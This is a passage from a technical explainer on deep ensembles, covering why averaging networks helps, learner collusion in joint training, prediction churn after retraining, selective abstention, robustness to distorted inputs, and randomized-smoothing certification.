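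Allen-Zhu and Li proved a general version for many classes with two features each. Their networks have two layers and apply the same weights to every patch of a picture. Let $\mu$ be the share of pictures that clearly show only one feature of their class. If the number of classes is large enough, with high probability a single network fits all the training data but misclassifies between $0.49\mu$ and $0.51\mu$ of new pictures, which is about half of the one-feature pictures. The average of a modest number of networks misclassifies at most $0.001\mu$.

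A single network has enough capacity to learn the features it misses. In distillation, a new network of the same size is trained to match the ensemble's output probabilities instead of only the labels. If the ensemble assigns a car image a small probability of being a cat because of the headlights, the new network can match that output only by learning to detect headlights. Allen-Zhu and Li prove that, in their setting, the distilled network does as well as the ensemble. In the CIFAR-100 experiment, distillation raised a single network's accuracy from 81.5% to 83.8%, compared with 84.7% for the ensemble.

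The proof covers small networks and idealised data, so experiments are needed to tell whether it applies to deep networks. Heat maps of ten separately trained networks showed that they relied on different parts of the same car. Allen-Zhu and Li also trained new networks on the output of a trained network's hidden layer, giving each one only an eighth of the layer's channels (a channel is one type of feature, computed at every position in the picture). This reduced the accuracy of a single new network from 76.1% to 69.2%, but that of an ensemble only from 79.6% to 78.2%. The result suggests that hidden layers also contain several separate sets of clues to the same answer.

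They also trained networks on artificial data without such structure. The inputs were random numbers from bell-shaped distributions, and other networks generated the labels. Ensembling did not consistently improve accuracy on this data. In one case, single networks reached 92.1% and their ensemble reached 91.7%.

Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that lower variance is usually not what makes deep ensembles more accurate. According to a Microsoft Research article about the same work, 100 networks typically do no better than ten. But the variance formula also predicts this, since ten members already achieve 90% of the possible improvement in squared error. Networks with nearly equal accuracy can also disagree on one picture in ten, so a small spread in overall accuracy does not rule out a large variance in individual predictions. The artificial data are stronger evidence for the conclusion, because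 they show that reducing variance need not correct any answers. The multi-view theory is perhaps best understood as explaining where the variance comes from in real pictures and why averaging it away makes more answers right.

### Trained features and fixed features

An older explanation is that an ensemble simply has more features to work with. Allen-Zhu and Li tested this with models whose features never change. If $W_0$ stands for a network's random starting weights and $W$ for its current ones, its output for an input $x$ is approximately

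$$f(W,x)\approx f(W_0,x)+(W-W_0)\cdot\nabla_W f(W_0,x),$$

as long as the weights stay close to where they started. The last factor lists how strongly the output reacts to a small change in each weight. A fixed-feature model uses these numbers, computed once at the random start, as its features. Training only decides how much weight each feature gets.

Allen-Zhu and Li compared averaging ten separately trained models with training the sum of all ten directly, as if it were one large model. The accuracies on CIFAR-100 were:

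| | One model | Ten trained separately, then averaged | Sum of ten trained directly | One model distilled from the ensemble |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary network (ResNet-28-2) | 76.4% | 81.1% | 73.2% | 79.0% |
| Fixed-feature model | 31.9% (best of ten) | 38.3% | 41.5% | 31.4% |

The older explanation holds when each network's features are fixed. Ten networks with different random starts have ten different sets of features, and training their sum finds the best way to combine all ten. Distilling the ensemble into a single network fails because that network has only one of the sets.

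Ordinary networks show the opposite pattern. A single network can learn most of what the ensemble has learned, but training the sum directly loses all or most of the gain. For wider networks, the sum reached 81.8% accuracy, compared with 81.5% for a single network and 84.7% for the ensemble. That sum included only four networks because memory was limited. The multi-view theory suggests that once one network in the sum recognises a car by its wheels, the loss on that picture is low for all of them, so the others learn little about windows.

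### Learner collusion

In *Joint Training of Deep Ensembles Fails Due to Learner Collusion*, Jeffares, Crabbé and colleagues (2023) found that training an ensemble's members jointly gave worse results than training them separately, even though joint training aims to minimise the ensemble's loss directly. On ImageNet, it lowered accuracy by 4 to 14 percentage points across all eight network designs they tested. Five ResNet-18s reached 68.1% when trained separately and 62.7% when trained jointly.

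To find out why, they used a training loss that moves gradually from one method to the other:

$$\text{members' average loss}-\beta\times\text{diversity}.$$

Diversity here is the members' average loss minus the ensemble's loss. With $\beta=0$, each member trains separately, and with $\beta=1$, training minimizes only the ensemble's loss.

Joint training can raise diversity without improving the ensemble. If two members both correctly predict 10, one can change its prediction to 15 and the other to 5 without changing their average or the joint loss. Jeffares and colleagues call this learner collusion. The members have not found different ways to solve the problem, and their opposite errors may no longer cancel on new data.

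They looked for collusion in networks that predicted numbers from four data tables. As $\beta$ approached 1, diversity rose sharply, often far above the ensemble's own squared error. Much of this diversity was artificial, because some members' predictions were too high on average and others' were too low. Removing these constant offsets doesn't change the ensemble's predictions, but it typically eliminated about half of the diversity at $\beta=1$. Leaving out a few members at random also hurt these ensembles much more than separately trained ones, because the remaining members' errors no longer cancelled out. On CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, joint training widened the gap between the loss on training images and the loss on new ones.

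Values of $\beta$ above 1 reward diversity even more, but Jeffares and colleagues prove that the training loss can then fall without limit while the members keep getting worse. The problems mostly appeared close to $\beta=1$, so the researchers consider partly joint training a possible direction for future work.

### Forcing strong networks to disagree

Abe and colleagues studied milder pressure as well as its opposite. They trained 574 ensembles of image classifiers, adding a term to the loss that rewarded or penalised disagreement between the members' probabilities. They tried four such terms, one of which is equivalent to the formula with $\beta$. The effect depended on the size of the networks:

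| Pressure during training | Small networks | Large networks |
|---|---|---|
| Towards more diversity | 73% of 86 ensembles improved | 61% of 134 got worse, and 29% did not change significantly |
| Towards less diversity | 56% of 82 got worse, and 40% did not change significantly | 74% of 149 did about as well or better |

On ImageNet, three ResNet-18s reached 71.5% with ordinary training and 70.2% with strong pressure towards diversity, equivalent to $\beta=0.9$.

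Most predictions of a large network are already confident and correct, so forcing the members of an ensemble to disagree tends to make correct predictions less confident. If two members both give the right class a probability of 0.99, they can disagree only if at least one becomes less confident. Lowering one of them to 0.69 reduces the average to 0.84. Diversifying only the wrong answers would help, but we can't know during training which answers on new pictures will be wrong. Abe and colleagues found on CIFAR-10 that most of the predictions with the greatest forced disagreement would have been correct without it. Small networks make more mistakes and are less often confident, so they have more to gain from forced disagreement.

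Probabilities cannot exceed 1, but when networks predict quantities without such a limit, one network's overestimate can cancel another's underestimate. Consistent with this, large networks benefited from extra diversity when they predicted numerical quantities rather than probabilities.

Mixing network designs can add diversity without making any member worse. Abe and colleagues built more than 1,000 ensembles from 304 trained networks. When the members were equally good, ensembles of mixed designs did slightly better than ensembles of a single design. But the best ensembles consisted of the strongest networks, even though these gave very similar answers.

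### Making hidden features differ

Networks can also be trained to differ at a hidden layer, where a difference in features need not make a correct answer less confident. Wald, Ulrich and colleagues (2023), in *Exploring new ways*, trained one network normally, then trained a second whose loss increased when a small linear map could predict its features at a chosen hidden layer from the first network's. They trained further networks in the same way against all earlier ones.

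The researchers measured shared errors with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 if two networks err on the same pictures as often as they would by chance, and 1 if they err on exactly the same ones. On CIFAR-10, kappa for two ordinary ResNet-34s was 0.52. The penalty lowered it to between 0.44 and 0.46, depending on the layer, and the second network's own accuracy fell by at most 0.4 percentage points.

The ensembles improved only a little, at best from 95.44% to 95.75% for two networks and from 95.94% to 96.13% for five. These gains are not much larger than the variation between repeated runs. Still, the experiment suggests that changing hidden features can reduce shared errors without the damage that Abe and colleagues saw at the output. Changing them this way may also make feature averaging harder, because the penalty rewards features that a linear stitching layer cannot translate. Wald and colleagues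 leave open whether such networks can still be stitched together.

### When the members make the same errors

Even networks with very different designs can fail on the same inputs. *Benchmarking CNNs, Vision Transformers, and Foundation Models* (Asare, 2026) compared six image classifiers that sort brain scans into three tumour types or "no tumour". Their designs and earlier training differed, but all six were then trained on the same scans. On 1,600 test images, their accuracy ranged from 94.5% to 95.6%. Four ways of combining them gave 95.4% to 95.8%, and none was significantly better than the best single classifier.

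All six classifiers were wrong on the same 52 images, which make up 59% to 73% of each classifier's errors. If their errors were independent, we would expect no such image in a test set of this size. The data probably cause many of these errors. Accuracy was about 98% or higher on images from one source but 80% to 85% on images from another, whose labels may be unreliable.

When Asare fitted a combining rule on part of the test set and applied it to the rest, accuracy rose to 97.5%, which is higher than the 96.75% of images that at least one classifier had got right. A combining rule can achieve this only if the errors follow a pattern it can learn, such as regularly mistaking one type of tumour for another. Plain averaging does not remove such a pattern, but it did improve the probabilities. The simple average had a log loss of 0.21, compared with 0.23 for the classifier with the lowest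 log loss.

Networks for graphs can agree even more closely. A graph, such as a road network, is a set of points, called nodes, joined by links. The most common type of graph network repeatedly mixes each node's features with those of its neighbours. In *Do Deep Ensembles Actually Capture Uncertainty in Graph Neural Networks?*, Vieira, Ribeiro and Borovitskiy (2026) tested ensembles of five networks on eight data sets. In classification, the ensembles typically gave the correct answers less than 1% more probability than a single network did. For predicting numbers, the gain was usually about 5% and at most about 14%. Earlier studies, mostly of images, had found gains of around 20%.

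The members' weights were not alike, since averaging them generally produced a worse network. They had reached nearly the same function in different ways, unlike the image networks of Fort and colleagues. Vieira and colleagues trace this to the mixing, which tends to make predictions similar at neighbouring nodes. If all members also match the known labels exactly, the variance of their predictions, summed over all nodes, is at most

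$$\frac{\rho-\mathcal E_{\min}}{\lambda}.$$

Here $\rho$ is an upper limit on the sum of squared differences between linked nodes' predictions, averaged over ensemble members. $\mathcal E_{\min}$ is the smallest such sum that still fits the labels, and $\lambda$ is small if some nodes are poorly connected to labelled ones. For example, suppose three nodes are linked in a row and the outer two are labelled 0. If a member predicts $v$ for the middle node, the sum is $2v^2$. With $\rho=2$, the average of $2v^2$ is at most 2, so the variance of $v$ across members is at most 1. Smooth predictions therefore limit how much members can disagree, but the bound doesn't guarantee that training produces smooth predictions.

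Language models from different companies also give similar forecasts. In the forecasting study, Aitchison and colleagues found that GPT-5's and Kimi K2.5's forecasts were close to Gemini 3 Pro's, while those of the model with extra forecasting training differed more. They measured the similarity of forecasts, not of errors, and two good forecasters will often agree because both are right. But the similarity did limit the benefit of combining the models. Mixing GPT-5 with Gemini 3 Pro improved on the better of the two by at most 0.6 points on a 100-point scale. Adding the specially trained model gained about 2.7 points, though some of that may reflect its own accuracy.

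## Do ensembles give the same answer after retraining?

Companies regularly retrain the networks they use, for example when new data arrive. The new version often has about the same accuracy as the old one but can answer many individual cases differently. In *Wisdom of the Ensemble*, Wang, Ghosh and colleagues (2020) give the example of a system that correctly advises a COVID-19 patient to self-isolate, then changes its advice after retraining. Ensembles reduce the changes caused by randomness in training. They help less with changes caused by new data, and they can make a wrong answer more likely to persist after retraining.

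### Same accuracy, different answers

In *Launch and Iterate* (2016), Cormier, Milani Fard and colleagues define churn as the share of inputs on which two models give different answers. Suppose the old model is right on 90% of inputs and the new one on 91%. At best, the new model keeps every correct answer and fixes another 1%, so churn is 1%. At worst, it fixes all 10% that the old model got wrong but makes new mistakes on 9%, so churn is 19%. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn is at most the sum of the two error rates.

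High churn can confuse users and makes progress hard to measure. In the best case above, every changed answer is an improvement, so checking ten of them is enough to show that the new model is better. In the worst case, only 10 in 19 changes are improvements, so showing the same thing takes almost 1,000 checks.

Jordan (2023), in *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with respect to Test Sets*, investigated why accuracy stays so steady while individual answers change. He trained a small network 60,000 times on CIFAR-10, varying only the random seed. Mean accuracy was 94.42%, with a standard deviation of 0.15 percentage points. He then split the test images in half. The quarter of runs that did best on the first half beat the average on the second half by only 0.02 points, so their lead on the first half was almost entirely luck.

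Errors on different pictures turned out to be nearly independent. For example, 36.2% of the networks got one picture right and 60.7% got another right. Independence predicts that 22.0% would get both right, and 21.8% did. A training run is therefore a bit like tossing thousands of coins, one for each picture and each with its own odds, so that losses on some pictures offset gains on others. If a run fails on picture $i$ with probability $\varepsilon_i$, the variance of its accuracy on $n$ pictures is

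$$\frac{1}{n^2}\sum_{i=1}^n\varepsilon_i(1-\varepsilon_i).$$

This predicts a standard deviation of 0.145 points, and Jordan measured 0.149. Two networks can still share many errors, because both are likely to fail on the same hard pictures.

Jordan estimates that on an unlimited supply of similar pictures, accuracy would vary between runs by only about 0.03 points, so training many networks and keeping the best one would be pointless. BERT-large, a language model that he fine-tuned 1,000 times on one task, was an exception. Its true quality varied by about 2.1 points, so some runs were better than others.

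### What Wang and colleagues proved

Wang and colleagues distinguish consistency from correct-consistency. Consistency is the share of inputs on which the old and new versions give the same answer, right or wrong, so it equals one minus churn. Correct-consistency is the share on which both are right. They consider a change from a right answer to a wrong one the most harmful case. Later papers call this a negative flip.

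If the two versions have accuracies $a$ and $a'$, correct-consistency lies between $\max(a+a'-1,0)$ and $\min(a,a')$. The two versions can't both be right more often than the less accurate one is, and if their accuracies add up to more than 100%, their correct answers must overlap by at least the excess. With accuracies of 90% and 91%, correct-consistency is between 81% and 90%.

Their main theorem compares two ensembles of $M$ members each. Let $s_j$ be the list of class probabilities from member $j$ of the old ensemble, and $\tilde s_j$ the list from its counterpart in the new one. Then

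$$\left\|\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M s_j-\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\tilde s_j\right\|\le\frac1M\sum_{j=1}^M\|s_j-\tilde s_j\|,$$

where the double bars stand for ordinary distance. The change in the average is the average of the members' changes, and changes in different directions partly cancel. The theorem assumes equal weights, but it does not require independent members or unchanged training data. A second theorem adds both versions' distances from the correct answer, as a measure of correct-consistency.

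However, these theorems are about probabilities, and a small change in probability can still change the answer. Suppose two old members give "yes" probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2, and their replacements give 0.7 and 0.2. Neither member's answer changes, but the average falls from 0.55 to 0.45, so the ensemble switches from "yes" to "no". The ensemble is then less consistent than its members, even though the theorem holds.

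Wang and colleagues also argue that adding a member of at least average accuracy improves correct-consistency with at least a certain probability. The minimum they prove is extremely small, because one of its factors is the ensemble's probability for the right class, multiplied across all test inputs. Even if that probability were 0.95 on each of 4,500 pictures, the product would be about $10^{-100}$. The case for ensembles therefore depends more on the arithmetic of voting and on experiments than on these theorems.

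### A borderline case

Suppose a newly trained network answers "yes" to a certain input with probability 0.8. Two such networks, trained independently, both answer "yes" with probability 0.64 and both answer "no" with probability 0.04, so they agree 68% of the time. By the earlier voting arithmetic, an ensemble of five that takes a majority vote answers "yes" with probability 0.942, so two independent ensembles of five agree with probability $0.942^2+0.058^2$, or about 89%.

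| | Two single networks | Two majority votes of five |
|---|---|---|
| Same answer | 68% | 89% |
| Both right, if "yes" is correct | 64% | 89% |
| Both right, if "no" is correct | 4% | 0.3% |
| Both wrong, if "no" is correct | 64% | 89% |

Voting makes the more common answer more stable, whether or not it is correct. If most networks answer "yes" but "no" is correct, retraining a single network has a fair chance of fixing the mistake, but retraining the ensemble rarely does. If networks are evenly split between "yes" and "no", two separately trained ensembles agree only half of the time, however many members they have.

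How often the common answer is right depends on the data. Yiding Jiang and colleagues found in 2021 that image networks approximately follow a rule called class-wise calibration. If 80% of networks call certain pictures cats, about 80% of those pictures are cats. Jordan uses this rule to explain the variation between runs. When our borderline inputs follow it, a majority vote of five networks raises accuracy on them from 68% to 77%. The chance that both versions are right rises from 52% to 71%, but the chance that both are wrong also rises, from 16% to 18%.

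### What happened in experiments

Wang and colleagues simulated retraining with three training sets of increasing size, each containing the previous one. They trained ResNets on the image datasets CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and fastText, a much simpler text classifier, to sort Yahoo! Answers questions by topic. Each ensemble averaged the probabilities predicted by its 20 members.

Training 20 separate networks takes a lot of computation, so the paper also introduces a "dynamic snapshot ensemble". During one training run, the size of the training steps repeatedly shrinks and jumps back up, and the method saves a copy of the network in each cycle. It keeps the copies that do well on held-back data, then starts again from new random weights, repeating the process until it has 20 members. This takes three to five times as much training as one network, and prediction still requires running all 20.

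| Data and method | Accuracy | Same answer | Both right | Same wrong answer | Training cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, one network | 85.8% | 85.4% | 79.9% | 5.5% | 1 |
| CIFAR-10, deep ensemble | 89.1% | 92.8% | 86.1% | 6.7% | 20 |
| CIFAR-10, dynamic snapshots | 88.5% | 93.0% | 85.6% | 7.4% | 3 |
| CIFAR-100, one network | 67.6% | 67.2% | 57.8% | 9.4% | 1 |
| CIFAR-100, deep ensemble | 75.6% | 85.7% | 71.3% | 14.4% | 20 |
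| CIFAR-100, dynamic snapshots | 75.6% | 85.7% | 71.4% | 14.3% | 4 |
| Yahoo! Answers, one classifier | 63.7% | 88.5% | 60.4% | 28.1% | 1 |
| Yahoo! Answers, deep ensemble | 65.6% | 92.8% | 62.6% | 30.2% | 20 |
| Yahoo! Answers, dynamic snapshots | 65.0% | 92.9% | 62.7% | 30.1% | 5.3 |

On both image collections, ensembles cut churn by at least half. Negative flips also became rarer. With dynamic snapshots, flips between the first two CIFAR-100 training sets fell from 8.8% of test pictures to about 3.4%. Although the ensembles made fewer mistakes overall, the share of inputs on which both versions gave the same wrong answer rose in all three tests, as in the borderline example.

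For single image networks, consistency was almost equal to accuracy, as class-wise calibration predicts. When that calibration holds, two networks agree with each other as often as one of them agrees with the correct label. The text classifier had 88% consistency but only 64% accuracy. It repeated most of its errors after every retraining, so averaging could correct few of them and raised accuracy by only one or two points.

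Combining copies of a network from a single training run helped less, probably because such copies resemble each other, as Fort and colleagues had found. On CIFAR-100, an ensemble of 20 copies from one longer run reached 76.9% consistency, compared with 85.7% for an ensemble from separate runs. Randomly switching off units in one network did not improve consistency on the image datasets and lowered it on the questions.

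### When the training data change

The borderline example assumes that every training run has the same 0.8 probability of answering "yes". New data can change this probability for all members at once, and averaging does not cancel a shared change.

Prastalo and Jablonka (2026), in *Reducing cross-sample prediction churn in scientific machine learning*, measured how retraining changes predictions on nine chemistry data sets, each with 304 to 4,658 training examples. To imitate a change of data, they resampled the training set for each retraining, as bagging does for each member of an ensemble. Two networks trained this way typically differed in accuracy by 1.3 to 4.2 percentage points, but they disagreed on 8.0% to 21.8% of the test examples. On the three data sets with the most uneven classes, predictions for the rarer class were two to four times as unstable as those for the common one.

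Deep ensembles of five networks hardly reduced churn when all five trained on the same sample, changing it by at most 0.6 percentage points on eight of the nine data sets. Bagging cut churn by 40% to 54% without reducing accuracy.

However, this comparison favours bagging. Five samples together contain about 99% of the original training set, compared with 63% for one sample, so two bagged ensembles see nearly the same data. The single networks and deep ensembles also trained on incomplete data, which hides bagging's usual disadvantage. The experiment shows that bagging averages out the effect of random sampling, but not that it would keep answers as stable after retraining on newly collected data.

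Prastalo and Jablonka also trained pairs of networks on separate samples with a penalty for giving different probabilities, the opposite of the pressure towards diversity that Abe and colleagues studied. This cut churn by a median of 65% compared with one network and lowered accuracy by 0.7 points on average. But the penalty lowered the accuracy of some pretrained networks by 11 to 26 points until the researchers made it much weaker. They warn that low churn does not mean the answers are correct, since a model that always makes the same mistakes has no churn.

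### Ensembles that can decline to answer

An ensemble can decline to answer when its members are nearly evenly split. Black, Leino and Fredrikson (2021), in *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions*, decide when it should do so with a statistical test on the votes for the two leading answers. The test computes the probability of a split at least as uneven as the observed one if both answers were equally likely. If that probability is at most a chosen limit $\alpha$, usually 0.05, the ensemble gives the leading answer. Otherwise it abstains.

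With ten members, a vote of nine to one passes because chance alone would produce a split at least that uneven only 2.1% of the time. For a vote of eight to two, the probability is 10.9%, so the ensemble abstains. A five-member ensemble always abstains, because even a unanimous vote would occur by chance 6.25% of the time. In the borderline example, a ten-member ensemble would answer only 38% of the time, and its answer would almost always be "yes".

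Black and colleagues prove that, for any input, an ensemble that can abstain has at most probability $\alpha$ of giving an answer other than the most common one across all possible training runs. If such ensembles abstain on at most a fraction $\beta$ of inputs on average, two of them differ on at most $2(\alpha+\beta)$ of inputs, counting cases where only one abstains. With $\alpha=0.05$ and $\beta=0.03$, the limit is 16%. The guarantee doesn't cover accuracy, because the most common answer can be wrong.

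The tests used seven data sets, mostly about credit and medicine. Among up to 24 single networks that differed only in their random seeds, at least two disagreed on 57% of the test cases in a small German credit data set and on 4% to 10% in the others. Selective ensembles of ten or more networks never contradicted each other when both answered. With twenty members, they abstained on 1.4% to 3.6% of cases in six data sets, but on 16.5% in the German credit data. If abstentions count as errors, their accuracy on the German credit data was 66.4%, compared with 74.7% for an ordinary ensemble.

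Consistency figures for ensembles that can abstain should be reported with the abstention rate. *Between Randomness and Arbitrariness* (2024) proves that allowing abstentions can never lower measured consistency if an abstention counts as agreeing with every answer. Under that rule, an ensemble that always abstained would get a perfect consistency score.

### Language models and cheaper methods

Updates to language models can also change many answers. Sheng and Lu (2026), in *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates*, compared successive versions of open models with 7 to 9 billion parameters. Llama 3 correctly answered 951 of 3,000 questions from MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test. Llama 3.1 got 277 of those 951 (29.1%) wrong, although its overall accuracy was only 0.6 points lower. From Qwen2.5 to Qwen3, 29.3% of the formerly correct answers became wrong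 on MMLU-Pro, but only 2.6% did on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

These updates changed much more than the random seed, so they do not show how much an ensemble would help. But *Assessing the Macro and Micro Effects of Random Seeds on Fine-Tuning* (2025) reports that changing only the seed when fine-tuning language models also causes significant variation in both overall scores and individual answers on two standard collections of language tasks.

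Keeping the new model close to the old one takes less computation than using an ensemble, because only one model has to run. Cormier and colleagues did this by mixing the correct label with the old model's output on training examples the old model got right. Jiang, Narasimhan and colleagues (2021), in *Churn Reduction via Distillation*, prove that training a new model to imitate the old one's outputs is equivalent to training it with an explicit limit on churn. However, too much imitation also prevents useful changes.

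Another option is to keep both versions. Adam, Haibe-Kains and Goldenberg (2023), in *Maintaining Stability and Plasticity for Predictive Churn Reduction*, combined the predictions of the old and new models and reported less churn than existing methods, with less computation than an ensemble. Sheng and Lu used the old language model for the 10% of inputs that seemed most at risk of a negative flip. In the three cases they examined, this repaired 27% to 31% of the negative flips but also undid some of the new model's improvements. Accuracy clearly rose in only one case, by 1.8 points.

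## Do ensembles withstand shifted, noisy and adversarial inputs?

Ensembles usually stay more accurate than single networks when inputs are unfamiliar, such as blurred pictures, or contain random noise, but they give little protection against inputs that someone has altered on purpose to cause a mistake.

### Distorted pictures

In *Can You Trust Your Model's Uncertainty?*, Ovadia, Nado and colleagues (2019) ran a large comparison of methods under distribution shift, where the data in use differ from the training data. They trained networks on ordinary pictures from CIFAR-10 and ImageNet, then tested them on pictures with 16 kinds of distortion, such as blur, each at five strengths. For a third task, predicting clicks on online advertisements from the company Criteo, they imitated shift by replacing some of the categories in the data with random ones.

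They compared deep ensembles of ten networks with a single network and with two remedies that need less computation, temperature scaling and dropout. Temperature scaling divides a network's logits by one number, chosen so that confidence matches accuracy on undistorted held-back data. Dropout again means averaging many runs of one network.

Two measures show how good the probabilities were. The Brier score adds up the squared differences between the predicted probabilities and the truth, which is 1 for the right class and 0 for the others. In the earlier cat example, network A scores 0.665, network B scores 0.065, and their averaged prediction scores 0.285. The calibration error is the average gap between confidence and accuracy. A network that is 90% sure of each of 100 answers but gets 80 right has a gap of 10 percentage points.

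The table gives the median over all shifted versions of each data set. Lower is better in every row.

| | One network | Temperature scaling | Dropout | Ensemble of ten |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, Brier score | 0.425 | 0.392 | 0.349 | 0.299 |
| CIFAR-10, calibration error | 12.7% | 4.9% | 3.4% | 3.7% |
| ImageNet, Brier score | 0.733 | 0.726 | 0.754 | 0.667 |
| ImageNet, calibration error | 10.2% | 7.2% | 4.3% | 3.2% |
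| Criteo, Brier score | 0.385 | 0.391 | 0.373 | 0.366 |
| Criteo, calibration error | 9.7% | 11.3% | 8.5% | 10.0% |

Ensembles had the best Brier score on all three data sets, and five members gave most of the gain. Networks with twice as many filters did no better than ordinary ones under medium or strong distortion, so extra parameters alone do not seem to explain the ensembles' lead.

The Brier score is a squared error, so by Krogh and Vedelsby's formula the ensemble improves on its members' average score by the spread of their probabilities. In the cat example, the members' average score is 0.365 and the spread is 0.08, so the ensemble scores 0.285. On CIFAR-10, the gain was larger for harder distortions. The ensemble lowered the score from 0.243 to 0.165 at the 25th percentile and from 0.747 to 0.572 at the 75th, so the networks seem to disagree more on badly distorted pictures. The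 ensemble's own score more than tripled between those percentiles, so it was still unreliable on badly distorted pictures, though more accurate than a single network.

On rotated and shifted handwritten digits, however, a method that learns a range of values for each weight did better than the ensemble, although it was hard to get working on larger tasks. Dropout also did better than the ensemble on the advertisements once more than 60% of the category values were random. In a test on DNA sequences, Ovadia and colleagues mixed bacteria from the ten classes in the training data with bacteria from 60 unknown classes. The ensemble did best, but fewer than 65% of its answers with at least 90% confidence were right.

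A more recent survey, Gillis and Trappenberg's *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning* (2026), still rates deep ensembles as the gold standard for judging how far to trust a prediction. It also gives some single-network methods top ratings for spotting unfamiliar inputs. These methods run the network only once and check how far the input's features lie from those of the training data. The ratings are qualitative, so they don't show how large the difference is today.

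### Giving each network a different view

The members of a deep ensemble all receive the same distorted picture. If the distortion pushes them all towards the same wrong answer, it adds bias, which averaging cannot remove. Yeo, Kar and colleagues (2021), in *Robustness via Cross-Domain Ensembles*, tried to avoid this by giving each network a different version of the picture. One network received the original, and seven others received the output of simple filters, such as a drawing of its edges, a greyscale copy or a slightly blurred copy. A change in brightness hardly affects the drawing of the edges, and blurring removes fine noise.

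One test ran eight ResNet-50s on ImageNet pictures with common distortions. Its error score is relative to AlexNet, an older network whose score is set at 100.

| | Error on ordinary pictures | Error score on distorted pictures |
|---|---|---|
| One network | 24.4% | 76.2 |
| Deep ensemble of eight | 21.5% | 70.4 |
| Eight networks with different views | 21.6% | 67.9 |

Both ensembles averaged their members' probabilities with equal weights. Ordinary ensembling produced most of the improvement on distorted pictures. The different views added another 2.6 points and did not noticeably worsen results on undistorted pictures.

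Equal weights make less sense when one view is useless for a particular distortion. For tasks that require a number for every pixel, such as estimating how far away each point in a room is, Yeo and colleagues therefore train each network to estimate its own uncertainty too. They weight each prediction in proportion to one divided by its variance. If one network estimates a distance of 2 metres with a standard deviation of 0.1 and another estimates 3 metres with a standard deviation of 0.3, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1, and the combined estimate is 2.1 metres. These weights vary between pictures and between pixels in the same picture, unlike the fixed unequal weights that Fokoué studied.

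The weights depend on good uncertainty estimates, but networks are often confident about bad predictions on distorted pictures. To correct this, the researchers trained the uncertainty estimates further on pictures with strong noise and blur, then tested the method on 11 other distortions. The weighted combination had lower errors than both a deep ensemble and an equal average of the same views. The deep ensemble's uncertainty estimate was less useful as a warning because it eventually stopped growing while the errors kept getting larger.

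### Why averaging reduces noise

The members of an ensemble usually receive the same noisy picture, so averaging helps against the noise only if the networks react differently to it. This is unlike averaging ten photographs of the same scene, each with its own random noise, which divides the variance of the noise by ten.

For small noise, we can calculate the effect. Let $\varepsilon$ be the list of noise values added to the pixels, and let $g_i$ list how strongly member $i$'s output reacts to each pixel. The output changes by approximately $g_i\cdot\varepsilon$. If the noise on each pixel is independent with variance $\sigma^2$, the variance of this change is $\sigma^2\|g_i\|^2$. The ensemble reacts according to the average of the lists, $\bar g$. If all the lists have the same length and every pair points in similar directions to the degree $\zeta$ (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated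 ones), then

$$\frac{\|\bar g\|^2}{\|g_i\|^2}=\frac{1+\zeta(M-1)}{M}.$$

This is the earlier variance formula with $\zeta$ in place of the correlation $r$, so averaging ten networks with $\zeta=0.5$ leaves 55% of the variance.

### Guaranteed resistance to small changes

Horváth, Müller and colleagues (2021), in *Boosting Randomized Smoothing with Variance Reduced Classifiers*, used this effect to strengthen a method that can prove a classifier's answer stable. Randomized smoothing makes many copies of a picture, adds different random noise to each, classifies all of them, and gives the most common answer. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves the leading answer with a probability of at least $p$, where $p$ is above one half, no change to the picture shorter than

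$$R=\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the smoothed answer. Here $\Phi^{-1}$ converts a probability into the corresponding number of standard deviations of a bell curve, and length means the square root of the sum of the squared pixel changes. With $\sigma=0.5$, a probability of 0.6 gives a radius of 0.13, 0.8 gives 0.42, and 0.99 gives 1.16.

An ensemble raises $p$ when its average answer is right. Suppose there are two classes, and under noise the right class's logit leads the other by $m$ on average, with a standard deviation of $s$. If the lead follows a bell curve, the right answer has probability $\Phi(m/s)$, and the radius simplifies to $\sigma m/s$. Halving $s$ therefore doubles the radius. Starting from $p=0.8$, ten members with $\zeta=0.5$ would raise the probability to 0.87 and the radius from 0.42 to 0.57. As with voting, an ensemble also makes a wrong average answer more stable,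 and the guarantee then applies to that wrong answer.

Because $p$ isn't known exactly in practice, Horváth and colleagues estimated a lower limit for it from 100,000 noisy copies of each picture, with at most a 0.1% chance that the limit was too high. On CIFAR-10, ensembling ten ResNet-110s raised the average certified radius from 0.535 to 0.648, counting wrong answers as a radius of zero. The share of pictures with a correct answer guaranteed up to a radius of 1 rose from 22.0% to 29.8%. The average radius rose less when training had already made the networks more consistent under noise, from 0.708 to 0.756 with one training method and from 0.707 to 0.730 with another. On ImageNet, ensembling three ResNet-50s raised the average radius from 0.875 to 0.968.

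These radii are small. A CIFAR-10 picture consists of 3,072 numbers, and a change of length 0.648 spread evenly over them alters each by about 3 of the 255 brightness steps. But the guarantee holds against every possible change within the radius, including ones no one has thought of yet.

Running ten networks on 100,000 copies of each picture takes a lot of computation, but using more copies with one network instead helps much less, because it only measures the same $p$ more precisely. In a calculation for one picture, an ensemble of 50 increased the expected radius by 191%, while 50 times as many copies for a single network increased it by 28%. Horváth and colleagues saved time by running two of the ten networks first, and the other eight only when those two disagreed. This kept 81% of the gain and made certification about three times as fast as running all ten.

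### Errors that an attacker chooses

An adversarial input is an ordinary input with a small change designed to make the network err. People usually don't notice the change. In a common test on pictures, each colour value may change by at most 8 on a scale from 0 to 255.

A designed change is much more harmful than random noise of the same size because it can target the direction in which the ensemble is most sensitive. A change to the picture of length $L$ has its greatest possible effect on the ensemble's output, about $L\|\bar g\|$, when it points in the same direction as $\bar g$. A random change usually points in a different direction, and with 3,072 numbers in the picture, its typical effect is about 55 times smaller. Using ten networks would reduce the worst case by a factor of only 3.2 if their reactions were completely unrelated, and by a factor of 1.35 if $\zeta=0.5$.

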